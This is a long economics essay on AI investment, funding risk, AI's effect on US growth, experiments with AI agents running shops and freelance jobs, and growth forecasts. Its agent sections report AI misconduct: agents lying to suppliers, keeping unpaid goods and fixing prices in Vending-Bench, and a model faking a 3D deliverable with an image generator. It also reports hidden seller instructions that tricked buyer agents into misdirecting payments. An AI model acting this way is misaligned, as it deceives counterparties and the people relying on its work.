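|---|---|---|---|---|
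| Planned revenue | 50 | 100 | 200 | 350 |
| Planned costs | 40 | 80 | 160 | 280 |
| Profit if sales arrive on time | 10 | 20 | 40 | 70 |
| Profit if sales arrive a year late | 10 | −30 | −60 | −80 |
| The same, with no increase in costs in year 3 | 10 | −30 | 20 | 0 |

The customers do come, and sales still double in the third year. But the developer has to order the third year's capacity by the start of the second, so a one-year delay leads to two years of losses. It needs $90 billion from reserves or investors to cover them. If it can cancel the extra capacity and freeze its other costs, it needs only $30 billion.

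Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Dwarkesh Patel in a February 2026 interview that a company that bought enough computing for $1 trillion of yearly revenue could go bankrupt if it earned $800 billion. He said that misjudging growth by a single year could be enough to cause this, and gave the risk as a reason for buying less computing than his own most optimistic forecasts would justify.

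Even current sales can be uncertain. In October OpenAI put its annualised revenue at about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier (Landymore, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, 2026).

Anthropic has since made commitments of its own totaling about $895 billion. Of this, $70 billion is due within 12 months, and the company had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so it could survive a bad year. The other $825 billion is harder to judge without a full payment schedule. Spread evenly over ten years, it would be about $83 billion a year. If computing took 60% of revenue, as in the example, Anthropic would need yearly revenue of about $138 billion, roughly twice its third-quarter pace. That increase is modest compared with its recent growth, but Anthropic would have to sustain those sales for a decade while competitors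 cut their prices.

The investment site InterCapital describes a deal under which Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing until May 2029, though either side can leave with 90 days' notice. The notice clause would protect Anthropic if sales came later than expected, but SpaceX would then have to find another customer for the same chips. The clause would also let SpaceX leave when computing capacity was scarce.

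The same uncertainty affects the cloud companies' order books. Microsoft has $677 billion in signed orders that it has not yet delivered. Such orders reassure lenders, but a contract with an AI developer is worth only what the developer can eventually pay.

### AI's share of US growth

US GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest in three years. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, estimated that AI investment had added about 1.3 percentage points to recent growth, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026). If that held for the third quarter, AI investment would account for about 30% of the growth.

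But the United States imports much of the equipment, and imports don't add to GDP. In the third quarter, investment in computers and software added about as much to growth as imports of computers and chips took away, according to the economist Menzie Chinn's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (Econbrowser, 2026). His figures leave out the construction of data centres and power stations, which employs American workers.

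An imported AI server leaves US GDP unchanged, because statisticians count it as investment and then subtract it as an import. The Russian newspaper Kommersant misread this subtraction when it concluded that AI investment is slowing US growth (*Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США*, 2026). It based that conclusion on analysts' calculation that AI imports had subtracted about 1.5 points from growth. Machine demand is growing fast, but much of the income it creates goes to chipmakers in other countries.

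The build-out also displaces some other spending. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that home building fell at a 3.3% annual rate as data centres crowded it out. Without AI, some of the labour and money used for data centres would have gone into houses.

### Spending out of AI share prices

AI also raises consumption by making shareholders richer. In *Can the AI Folks Save Democracy?*, the economist Dean Baker assumed that people spend 2 to 3 cents a year for each dollar of share wealth. US shares had gained nearly $30 trillion in five years, so he calculated that these gains supported $600 billion to $900 billion of yearly consumption, or 2% to 3% of GDP.

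That calculation covers the whole stock market, but share prices would probably have risen somewhat without AI, if only because of inflation and ordinary profit growth. Foreigners also own some of the shares. Estimates of how much people spend of each extra dollar of wealth differ too. Bayraktar's figure was 1.6 cents, while Oxford Economics, quoted by Fortune (2025), put it at 5 cents, up from less than 2 cents in 2010. The table applies these figures to Baker's $30 trillion.

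| Yearly spending per dollar of share wealth | If AI caused the whole gain | If AI caused half of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 cents | $480 billion | $240 billion |
| 2 cents | $600 billion | $300 billion |
| 3 cents | $900 billion | $450 billion |
| 5 cents | $1,500 billion | $750 billion |

Using Baker's own figure of 2 to 3 cents and assuming that half of the gain is due to AI, the effect is 1% to 1.5% of GDP. The assumption of half is a guess, since nobody knows how share prices would have moved without AI. Even so, the effect could easily be as large as AI investment's direct contribution to demand after subtracting imports.

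Baker used a different calculation to reach about $1 trillion, as Wilkins recounts in *Tech CEOs Say AI Is Ushering in an Age of Abundance*. Before the pandemic, Americans' pay equaled 75% to 76% of their consumption, but by late 2025 it was below 72%. At the old ratio, $72 of pay would correspond to about $95 of consumption instead of $100, so Baker treated the difference as spending that wages could not support.

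This method is weaker because the ratio can fall for other reasons. Workers' share of US income fell to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947, and the productivity gains behind this largely predate the AI boom, according to the economist Gregory Daco, quoted in Fortune (2026). When income moves from wages to profits, owners spend some of it, so consumption rises relative to pay regardless of share prices. Households have also been spending their savings, according to The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable*.

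Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a US think tank, calculated that a $10 trillion fall in share wealth would cut consumption by about $200 billion, or 0.65% of GDP. He considers this less frightening than 2008, partly because people cut their spending more when house prices fall than when share prices do, and partly because he thinks financing is less fragile now. The *AI Bubble Monitor* (2026), published by Baker's employer, the Center for Economic and Policy Research, estimates that investors would lose close to $40 trillion if share prices returned to their average level relative to profits. If consumption fell by 2 cents for each dollar lost, it would drop by $800 billion, or about 2.6% of GDP.

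Mitra and Rapach's *Downside Risk to the Stock Market and Consumption* (2026) also projects substantial falls in consumption if the S&P 500 drops by 25%, 35% or 50%. A crash would probably reduce investment at the same time. As the Economic Policy Institute's *How AI spending is impacting the U.S. economy* points out, share prices and data-centre orders both depend on expected AI profits. The circularity objection already applies to today's economy, since some households are spending wealth that exists because investors expect future customers.

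### Whether AI funds itself today

The AI sector does not fund itself today. Anthropic comes close to covering its own costs, but OpenAI does not. Together they took in about $27 billion in the third quarter and spent about $38 billion, excluding OpenAI's share-based pay. Customers covered about 70% of the two developers' costs, which include research as well as running the current models. The cloud companies' profits from cloud services fall far short of their spending on expansion.

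The owners of those companies can fund much of it from other profits. This brings the economy closer to the breakaway condition, which includes the savings of all owners, but it doesn't make AI self-funding. According to 王馨霖's survey, the rating agency S&P expects six of the largest builders to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029. Until then they will need lenders, new shareholders or large reserves.

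Baker doubts that all of today's revenue reflects useful work. In the CEPR monitor he pointed to companies, including Amazon, that rewarded employees for using more AI whether or not it helped. In July he also noted a week in which use of US models fell on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, but Anthropic's revenue then rose 47% in the third quarter, so demand was not falling generally. His stronger argument is that competition could pass most of AI's benefits on to customers, because Chinese models that are good enough for most purposes cost a fifth or a tenth as much as the leading American ones. AI could then spread widely without repaying the people who funded it, as happened with optical fibre.

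The investment manager PIMCO estimates that if AI had 4.9 billion monthly users who each brought in $20 a month, yearly revenue would be about $1.2 trillion, or 4% of US GDP. Anthropic and OpenAI together now earn about 9% of that. PIMCO also calculates that if AI's only benefit were to save labour, labour's share of income would have to fall by about four percentage points to pay for it. At the spending rates in Imas's example, moving $1.2 trillion from workers to owners would reduce consumption by $840 billion a year. AI could then cover its own costs and still leave other businesses with fewer customers, unless owners spent or invested the difference.

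## Tests of AI agents that earn and spend money

Most firms use AI only to help their staff, but in a few experiments AI agents have taken on whole jobs, run shops and bargained over purchases with little supervision. These experiments directly test whether an agent can earn more than it costs to run and whether it spends money sensibly.

### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures how often AI agents complete freelance projects to a professional standard. It uses 240 projects that professionals had already finished, including floor plans, animations and data analysis. The median project cost $200 and took a professional 11.5 hours. An agent receives the client's brief and files. Three people compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether it is at least as good and whether a reasonable client would accept it.

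In October 2025 the best of six agents, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Professionals had charged $1,720 for those projects and $143,991 for the whole set, so Manus completed 1.2% of the work by value. Nobody paid Manus, because the clients already had the professionals' work. Many of the failures were crude. Some agents delivered eight seconds of video when the client had asked for eight minutes, and almost 18% of the deliverables had corrupted files.

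The Center for AI Safety, one of the two organisations behind the index, put Claude Fable 5 at 15.8% in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, gives a figure of 16.1% for July 2026. Some of that improvement came from giving the newer agents up to 24 hours for each project, more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI to criticise their drafts.

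The latest jump in scores came from Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports a score of 41.3% for the model, compared with 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

### What an attempt can cost

Suppose a client pays a price V only if the work is acceptable, and an agent succeeds with probability p. On average an attempt brings in p × V, so the agent loses money if an attempt costs more than that. This is the limit for a $200 job:

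| Best system at the time | Success rate | Break-even cost of an attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Manus, October 2025 | 2.5% | $5.00 |
| Claude Fable 5, mid-2026 | 15.8% | $31.60 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 41.3% | $82.60 |

The Center for AI Safety let most models spend up to $50 on each project and Fable 5 up to $150. At Fable 5's success rate, an agent that spent $37.50 on each attempt at a $200 job would lose money on average. At Fable 5.2's rate, an agent would make an average profit of $32.60 on the same job if each attempt cost $50, and would lose $67.40 if each cost $150. But most attempts cost less than the cap, and many jobs pay more than $200. At the average price of $632.60, Fable 5.2 could spend up to $261 on an attempt and still break even on average, provided it did as well on expensive projects as on cheap ones. It may do roughly as well, because the Center found that success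 rates did not fall on projects that had taken professionals longer.

The model with the highest success rate isn't always the most profitable. Playtech's *Un test de programare arată cât de mult plătesc companiile pentru AI* describes a test in which the news site VentureBeat planted bugs in a real program and gave each model 15 attempts to fix them. Fable 5.2 succeeded ten times for about $89, and Opus 5.5 succeeded nine times for about $29. With failed attempts included, each success cost about $8.90 with Fable and $3.22 with Opus.

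The break-even figure also leaves out the cost of finding the client, agreeing on the brief and checking the result. The index's evaluators took 11.4 minutes on average to judge a project, which would cost $7.60 at $40 an hour. That is more than the $5 allowance in 2025 but only about 9% of the $82.60. Outside a test, the checker would have no professional's version to compare the work with and might need much longer.

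AI can't yet take over the checking reliably. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge, which accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted only 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 was supposed to model a bathroom in 3D but faked the picture of it with an image generator. To catch this, the judge would have had to open the 3D file and inspect it. A freelancer who sent clients such work would soon lose them, and the formula leaves out that loss too.

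Competition from agents would also push prices below the $200 that people charged. If the same job paid $80, Fable 5.2 could spend only $33 on an attempt. AI could then do far more of the work but earn less from each job.

Finally, someone has to pay for building the model. If an average attempt earned $30 after the costs of computing and checking, repaying $1 billion of development would take more than 33 million attempts. The price that developers charge for computing already covers some of their research costs, but at OpenAI, for one, it falls far short of covering them all.

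Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that even a high score on the index would not mean that AI could automate whole digital professions, because the tasks are well defined and self-contained. The index excludes work that involves talking to the client or belonging to a team. But an agent doesn't need to replace a profession to cover its costs, because it can turn down jobs it does badly. If Fable 5.2 could predict half of its failures and skip those projects, its success rate on the rest would rise to 58%, and it could spend up to $117 per $200 job and still break even on average.

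### Running a vending machine

An agent running a shop has to decide what to buy, unlike a freelance agent, which gets its instructions from a client. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop was a mini-fridge with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment (*Anthropic's Three Experiments Letting Claude Do Business*, 2026). The instructions, quoted in Willison's *Project Vend*, told Claude that it owned the machine, had to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

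The AI agent running Anthropic's store lost money in the first phase of the test. Employees persuaded it to sell tungsten cubes at a heavy loss, and at one point it claimed to be a person wearing a blue blazer. A second phase, published in December 2025, used newer models and better tools and made a profit, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, though people could still manipulate the agent.

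Another of these machines, in the offices of the *Wall Street Journal*, went bankrupt after reporters persuaded the AI agent running it to give away all its stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Futurism reports that the agent had also bought a PlayStation 5, wine and a fish. The reporters were trying to break it, so it would probably have lost less money with ordinary customers, though it might have lost more to professional fraudsters.

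Andon Labs also runs simulations, where it can test many models under the same conditions. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) reports that in the first version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini made a profit in most runs. But every model had some runs in which it misread a delivery schedule, forgot an order or went off on a tangent from which it rarely recovered. Running out of memory didn't seem to be the cause.

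*Vending-Bench 2*, the current version of Andon Labs' test, gives an agent $500 to run a vending machine for one simulated year. The agent pays $2 a day for the machine's spot, finds suppliers on the internet, orders by email and sets prices. Some suppliers overcharge or go out of business, and customers can demand refunds at any time. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year.

Claude Opus 4.6 led in early 2026 with about $8,000, and by September the best result had almost doubled. The table gives rounded average balances from the September round, reported in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), along with the fees for using each model where Andon Labs stated them.

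| Model | Balance after a year | Fees for the model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 | $810 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 | $104 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 | – |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 | $476 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,400 | – |
| Grok 4.3 | $35 | – |

For the three models with known fees, the fees came to about 5% of the balance or less, so these agents earned many times what they cost to run, though only from simulated customers. They also could have earned much more. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, four times as much as GPT-6 Astra made.

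Some agents lied to get better prices. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told another supplier that it paid $1.00, and the supplier matched the invented price. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that it hadn't paid for. In a version where several agents run machines at the same location, Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a price-fixing cartel in all six of its games. Opus 5.5 considered colluding about 30 times but never did. A real business that cheated its suppliers or fixed prices would risk lawsuits and fines, so its profits might not last. But according to Andon Labs, GPT-6 Astra made more money than any other agent and never lied, so an agent doesn't have to cheat to do well.

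Claude Fable 5.2, the best freelancer, came only 12th when Andon Labs tested it in November 2026, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). It recognised the simulation and recalled details from the published paper, such as each product having a set price elasticity. It suspected a trap when a supplier went bankrupt, and it treated customers' complaints as exam questions. It also bargained weakly and placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices.

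Fable 5.2 may be bad at running a shop, or it may have done badly because it didn't take the simulation seriously. The results can't distinguish between these explanations, and the simulation will become less informative as more models recognise it.

### Shops with real rent

Tests in real shops avoid that problem, but few have been run. In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market in San Francisco and put Luna, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, in charge. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Luna had $100,000, a company credit card and two human employees, and that the shop's rent was $7,500 a month.

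Luna found painters on Yelp, instructed them by phone, paid them and left a review, according to Bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg article. It also ordered too many kinds of scented candle. The shop had lost about $13,000 by then, and Luna calculated that it needed to make about $500 a day to break even. Rent alone is about $250 a day. When an SFGate reporter visited in September, the shop had no customers and was still losing money, according to Slashdot.

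Many new shops run by people also lose money in their first months, and Andon Labs didn't open a second shop with a human manager for comparison. Its founders had said they didn't expect much profit. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reported after two weeks that an agent running a café in Stockholm for the same company had a busier start, but two weeks of good sales don't show whether a café can pay its rent.

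The painters got real work because an AI chose them, so in this limited sense agents already direct demand. They also buy services for their own operation. According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), the agents behind its seven office vending machines decided what to stock and where to buy it, and could pay Andon Labs a fee to restock the machines.

### Agents that buy for other people

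A shopping agent spends its user's money on what the user wants, so it mainly affects which seller gets paid and how much. Anthropic tested such agents in Project Deal, which Digital Commerce 360 (2026) describes as a pilot with employee volunteers. Claude agents haggled over the employees' belongings on their behalf. The 69 participants had $100 each, and the agents closed 186 deals worth a little over $4,000, or roughly $22 per deal.

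Anthropic also gave some participants a stronger model than others. The stronger agents got better prices, and the people with weaker ones didn't notice they were doing worse. Like the lower commissions in Bloch's scenario, a better bargain moves money from seller to buyer and doesn't by itself raise total spending. The volunteers were colleagues with little reason to cheat one another.

In November 2025, Microsoft researchers released Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market that included dishonest sellers. In one set of experiments, 100 customer agents ordered meals and home improvements from 300 business agents. The customer agents tended to accept the first offer they received, so replying quickly gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage over offering better quality. Instructions hidden in a seller's messages could also trick some models, including GPT-4o, into sending their payments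 to the wrong business. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted these attacks.

These models are more than a year old, and newer ones may compare offers more carefully. If the habit persisted, businesses would have a reason to spend on faster replies instead of better meals, which would increase machine demand without giving customers anything they wanted.

### How much agents pay

Figures for shopping by AI often include purchases that people made themselves. The software company Salesforce estimated that AI and agents influenced $67 billion of online sales worldwide in the week around Thanksgiving 2025, about a fifth of the total. That figure would include a product someone bought by hand after reading a chatbot's recommendation.

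Payments that software makes on its own were much smaller. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase developed x402, a system that lets a program pay for data or computing as it requests them. In March 2026 the news site CoinDesk put x402's volume at about $28,000 a day, much of it from tests rather than real purchases. At that rate, a year's payments would total about $10 million, less than Amazon's capital spending every half hour in the third quarter of 2026. Agents' payments may have grown a lot since March, and x402 is only one of several systems. But nearly all machine demand so far consists of orders for chips, buildings and electricity that managers at large companies approve.

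### Whose money an agent spends

Suppose an agent runs a vending machine with $500 from its owner. It spends $400 on snacks, $50 on computing and $50 on restocking, then sells the snacks for $600. The agent chose all $500 of purchases, which are intermediate demand. But the $600 of final demand came from customers, who probably earned the money as wages. The $100 profit belongs to the owner, who can let the agent spend it on a second machine or withdraw it and spend it on a holiday.

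The same is true of Luna's budget. SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that Andon Labs signed the lease and employs the two shop assistants. Three years' rent comes to $270,000, almost three times Luna's budget, and the landlord can demand it from Andon Labs whatever happens to the shop. Luna also applied for a loan, but Andon Labs would owe any debt. If the founders cancelled the credit card, Luna's orders would stop.

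US law has long allowed software to make contracts. Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, under which two programs can form a contract even if no person looked at the terms. A federal law from 2000 requires the program's action to be legally attributable to the person it binds.

Owners therefore can't easily blame the software. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong information about a discount for bereaved travellers. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

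The law is less clear when an agent exceeds its instructions. Suppose a user tells an agent to spend at most $300 on a flight and it buys a $900 ticket. The airline, which couldn't have known about the limit, might argue that the user has to pay because the user gave the agent the means to buy. The user might reply that nobody authorised the purchase. Courts have decided few cases of this kind. The uncertainty gives users a reason to set hard spending limits or approve large purchases themselves, which slows the handover of buying to agents.

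People also still catch agents' legal mistakes. In the second phase of Project Vend, the agent was ready to agree on a fixed price for onions delivered months later, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures.

The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that a person could give an AI something close to its own property. The person would set up a limited liability company, write into its operating agreement that an AI makes all the decisions, and then leave the company without any members. The company would own the money and sign the contracts, and no owner could take the profits. But many states dissolve a company that has had no members for a certain period, often 90 days, and courts might refuse to recognise the arrangement. If it worked, the AI could spend only while the company had money, and unpaid sellers could still sue the company.

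## What forecasts assume about buyers, money and delay

Forecasts of explosive growth assume AI far more capable than the agents that lost money running shops. Four of them are detailed enough to show who buys what the AI makes, who pays for it beforehand and how fast firms adopt it. They are Epoch AI's GATE model, Tom Davidson's model of AI "takeoff", the AI 2027 scenario, and a comparison of two possible futures by RAND, a US research organisation.

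### GATE and its planner

*GATE* (2025), by Ege Erdil and colleagues, links computing power to the growth of the world economy. Investment in chips and research increases "effective compute", which is computing power multiplied by software efficiency. As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of all tasks, and more "digital workers" are available for each task. Output rises, and part of it pays for more chips and research.

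Nobody in the model has to find a customer. An imaginary planner divides each year's output between consumption and four kinds of investment: chips, hardware research, software research and other equipment. The planner's aim is to make people's consumption as valuable as possible over all future years. An extra dollar is worth less to people who already consume a lot, and less if it comes later. In a simplified yearly version, the planner invests another dollar as long as:

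R > (1 + β) × (c₂ / c₁)^η

R is what a dollar invested this year will be worth next year, and c₁ and c₂ are consumption per person this year and next. β measures impatience, and η sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people consume more.

Suppose β is 2%, η is 1, and consumption will rise from $100 to $130 next year because AI is making everyone richer. A dollar invested this year must then be worth at least $1.33 next year. If a dollar of chips will be worth $1.50, the planner buys more chips. This leaves people with less to consume this year and more next year, which raises the required return above $1.33. Building faster also costs more per machine, which lowers the actual return below $1.50. In an illustration of the model's cost formula, adding $10 of equipment to a stock of $100 costs $11, but adding $50 costs $75. The planner stops buying more when the actual return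 equals the required return.

Under this rule, present spending depends on future demand. Next year's output is valuable because people will consume it or reinvest it. In the basic version, the planner knows exactly how much AI will be able to do. A single representative household stands for both workers and owners, so a shift from wages to profits can't reduce spending.

Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), a collection of published forecasts, reports that with GATE's default settings, the world economy grows 30% a year by 2035, and the best amount to invest in AI in 2025 was about $25 trillion. That is nearly 25 times what Goldman Sachs forecasts the world will invest in AI in 2026 (*Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026*, 2026).

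The gap doesn't prove that investors are too cautious, because a planner counts every benefit to society, while a company counts only what it can charge for. Real investors also don't know how well AI will work. Erdil doesn't expect 30% average growth in the United States over the next ten years. But if growth on GATE's schedule requires this much spending, the schedule is already out of date.

### Davidson's "wake-up"

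In his model of AI takeoff, Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, replaced the planner with a rule of thumb. Investment grows at roughly its existing pace until AI could "readily" automate 6% of the world's cognitive tasks, measured by their economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that automating a task would be profitable and that firms could make the necessary changes within a year if they made it a priority. Investors then "wake up", and spending speeds up:

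- Spending on hardware research grows by 17% a year, up from about 4%.
- The number of people working on AI software grows by 25% a year, up from about 20%.
- World spending on AI chips doubles about every three years.
- The share of the world's AI chips working on the largest training run triples each year until it reaches a cap.

Davidson also caps spending on hardware research and on the largest training run at about 1% of world output each. As AI automates more tasks, research speeds up and the economy grows, so the same share of output buys more chips.

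Davidson estimates that automating 20% of cognitive tasks would add about $10 trillion a year to world output. By the same estimate, automating 6% would add about $3 trillion. In his model, investors respond to what AI *could* do, so nobody needs to have sold $3 trillion of AI services. He suggests the money might come from AI companies' revenue or from outsiders impressed by demonstrations, but he models neither in detail. He calls his investment rules "hacky assumptions".

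So far investors have been more eager than Davidson assumed. He assumed that spending on chips would take three years to double, even after the wake-up. Wachter and Wachter (2026) report in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that the five largest US technology companies spent $380 billion on long-lived equipment in 2025, and that forecasters expect about twice as much in 2026.

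### AI 2027 and its revisions

AI 2027 is a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon becomes far more capable than people. The scenario includes paying customers. A supplement, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), projected that the leading developer's revenue and costs would both roughly triple each year, with revenue reaching an annual rate of $50 billion by the end of 2026. Large technology companies would supply much of the computing, as Microsoft and Amazon already did for OpenAI and Anthropic.

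By late 2027, the leading developer in the scenario uses more than half of its computing power to run research experiments and produce training data. The bypass argument described earlier therefore applies, but the developer must still sell services that run on the remaining computing power to help pay for the research.

AI revenue and investment have grown faster than Dean expected. By October 2026, Anthropic had passed the $50 billion in annual revenue that he projected for the leading developer, and OpenAI had roughly reached it. Dean projected that spending on AI data centres would be $600 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027. Goldman Sachs now expects world AI investment to pass $1 trillion in 2026, though the comparison is rough because its figure may include more than data centres.

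According to FutureSearch, a forecasting company, the forecasters pushed their dates later during 2025 and then brought them forward again in early 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The automated coder arrives when an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The group later estimated that AI was advancing at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, and it now also uses AI companies' revenue to predict when automated coders will arrive. Its forecasts assume that development goes as fast as the technology allows, so they leave out any slowdown that governments might impose.

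### RAND's two worlds

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2025), compares two extremes. In "Tool World", AI only helps people work. In "Agent World", it can also replace them, and its owners can make more copies of it. Across many simulations of 2025 to 2045, Agent World's economy grows 3.8 percentage points a year faster on average, and by 2045 its output is about 3.6 times as large.

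Those two averages don't describe the same typical economy. A steady lead of 3.8 points would make Agent World only about twice as large after 20 years, and the median lead of 2.6 points would make it about 1.7 times as large. The average ratio is higher because output becomes enormous in a few runs. For example, if nine runs gave a ratio of 2 and one gave 18, the average would be 3.6.

The two assumptions that best explain the difference between the worlds are how much the economy invests in computing and how many agents a given amount of computing can support. Sytsma assumes that AI is safe and that firms deploy it without major transition costs, and presents the result as an upper bound on the economic benefit. Tool World grew faster in about 2% of the simulations, where computing was scarce and the agents were inefficient.

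| Forecast | Who buys first | Where the money comes from before AI pays | How long diffusion takes | Can output go unsold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GATE | One household that stands for everyone | Current output, which a planner divides up | No delay once AI can do a task, but fast expansion costs more | No |
| Davidson | Not specified | Investors, who spend more once AI could do 6% of cognitive tasks | No delay in the model | No |
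| AI 2027 | Customers of the leading developers | Revenue, technology companies and other investors | Fast enough for revenue to triple each year | Not examined |
| RAND | Not specified | An assumed rate of investment in computing | No major transition costs | No |

### What economists and technologists expect

Most economists' forecasts are much lower. Cunningham's collection contains 14 forecasts from 2023 to 2025, and in 12 of them AI adds less than three percentage points to annual growth. The median is about 0.7 points, using the midpoint of each range. The lowest, by Daron Acemoglu, is 0.07 points. The two highest are GATE, at 30%, and a model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, at 18%. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because some measure productivity and others total output.

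From October 2025 to February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 69 economists, 52 specialists from AI companies and policy organisations, 38 people with excellent forecasting records and 401 members of the public to predict the US economy in 2030 and 2050. The median respondent in every group expected growth of 2.5% a year, according to the institute's working paper, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Typical forecasts from governments and private firms are 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run.

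On average, the economists gave a 47% chance to "moderate" progress by 2030, in which AI completes five-day programming tasks and robots do basic housework, and a 14% chance to "rapid" progress, in which AI could run a company as well as a competent chief executive. Even assuming rapid progress, their median forecast for growth in 2050 was 3.5%. In that case, they expected the richest tenth of Americans to hold 80% of the country's wealth by then, and 55% of adults to be working or looking for work, down from 62.6% in 2025. The survey closed months before METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast as before.

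Some technologists expect far more. *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), from the US think tank FAI, quotes Elon Musk predicting double-digit growth within 12 to 18 months and possibly triple-digit growth within about five years. An OpenAI employee who writes as Roon guessed that US growth would exceed 5% in 2027. A single quarter at that pace would not be unusual enough to show that AI had changed the trend, but a quarter at 10% would be hard to explain without AI or recovery from a disaster.

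The think tank also revisited a 2001 claim by the inventor Ray Kurzweil that technology would let the US economy grow by more than 3.5% a year. Between 2002 and 2024, growth exceeded that rate only in 2004 and 2021. Kurzweil has since argued that GDP leaves out most of the value of free digital services. That may be true, but providing free services doesn't repay the investors who funded the data centres.

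### How much of the disagreement is about diffusion

Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise productivity by about 0.7% over ten years. He assumes that AI could affect 20% of tasks and that firms will find it profitable to automate 23% of those in that time, which makes 4.6% of all tasks. He also assumes that AI saves 27% of the labour cost of each automated task. Multiplying 4.6% by 27%, and then by labour's share of all costs, which is somewhat more than half, gives the 0.7%. The table shows the effect of changing his assumptions one after another.

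| Assumption | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu's estimate | 0.7% |
| Firms automate all the tasks AI could affect, instead of 23% | 3.1% |
| AI could affect every task, but firms still automate 23% | 3.6% |
| AI could affect every task, and firms automate them all | 15% |
| The same, and AI does the work for free | 57% |

Diffusion and capability matter about equally here, and each multiplies the effect of the other. The formula is unreliable for changes as large as those in the last row, but even 57% over ten years is only 4.6% a year. Most of the difference between Acemoglu and GATE therefore comes from how they model AI's role in production, rather than from diffusion or capability. Acemoglu treats AI as a way to cut the cost of existing work, while GATE lets owners keep adding digital workers and reinvesting what they produce, as with the robots in the growth models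 described earlier.

The more modest forecasts depend heavily on the choice of data. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same kind of formula as Acemoglu but read the evidence differently, and got 0.68 points a year, almost ten times his figure.

The survey also suggests that AI capability isn't the main source of uncertainty about growth. When the economists assumed rapid AI progress, their median growth forecast rose by only about one percentage point, but their 80% range for 2050 ran from 1% to 7%. The reasons they gave included delays of several decades with earlier technologies, the time it takes to build power stations, and an ageing population. A lack of customers was not a main theme.

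Forecasters may also be measuring diffusion wrongly. Cunningham says that the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a US policy research group, assumed 40% to 50% of workers would use generative AI by the end of its first decade. The survey of workers discussed earlier had already found 41% using it after three years, though few of them used it daily.

### Adding a delay to Davidson's model

Davidson's results show how much inertia could delay AI progress. In his best-guess case, it takes five years to go from AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them. Over that period, effective compute in the largest training run grows 10,000-fold. If companies used AI only for demonstrations, so that automation never sped up research or economic growth, the same progress would take 12 years.

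A simple equation reproduces both results and allows for delays in between:

yearly change in x = ⅓ × e^(0.53 × x_L)

Here x is the number of tenfold increases so far, and x_L is that number L years earlier. L is the delay before more capable AI starts to speed up research and investment. Without a delay, progress is about eight times as fast at the end as at the beginning.

| Delay (L) | Years from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks |
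|---|---|
| None (Davidson) | 5 |
| 1 year | 6.5 |
| 2 years | 7.5 |
| 5 years | 9.6 |
| AI never speeds anything up (Davidson) | 12 |

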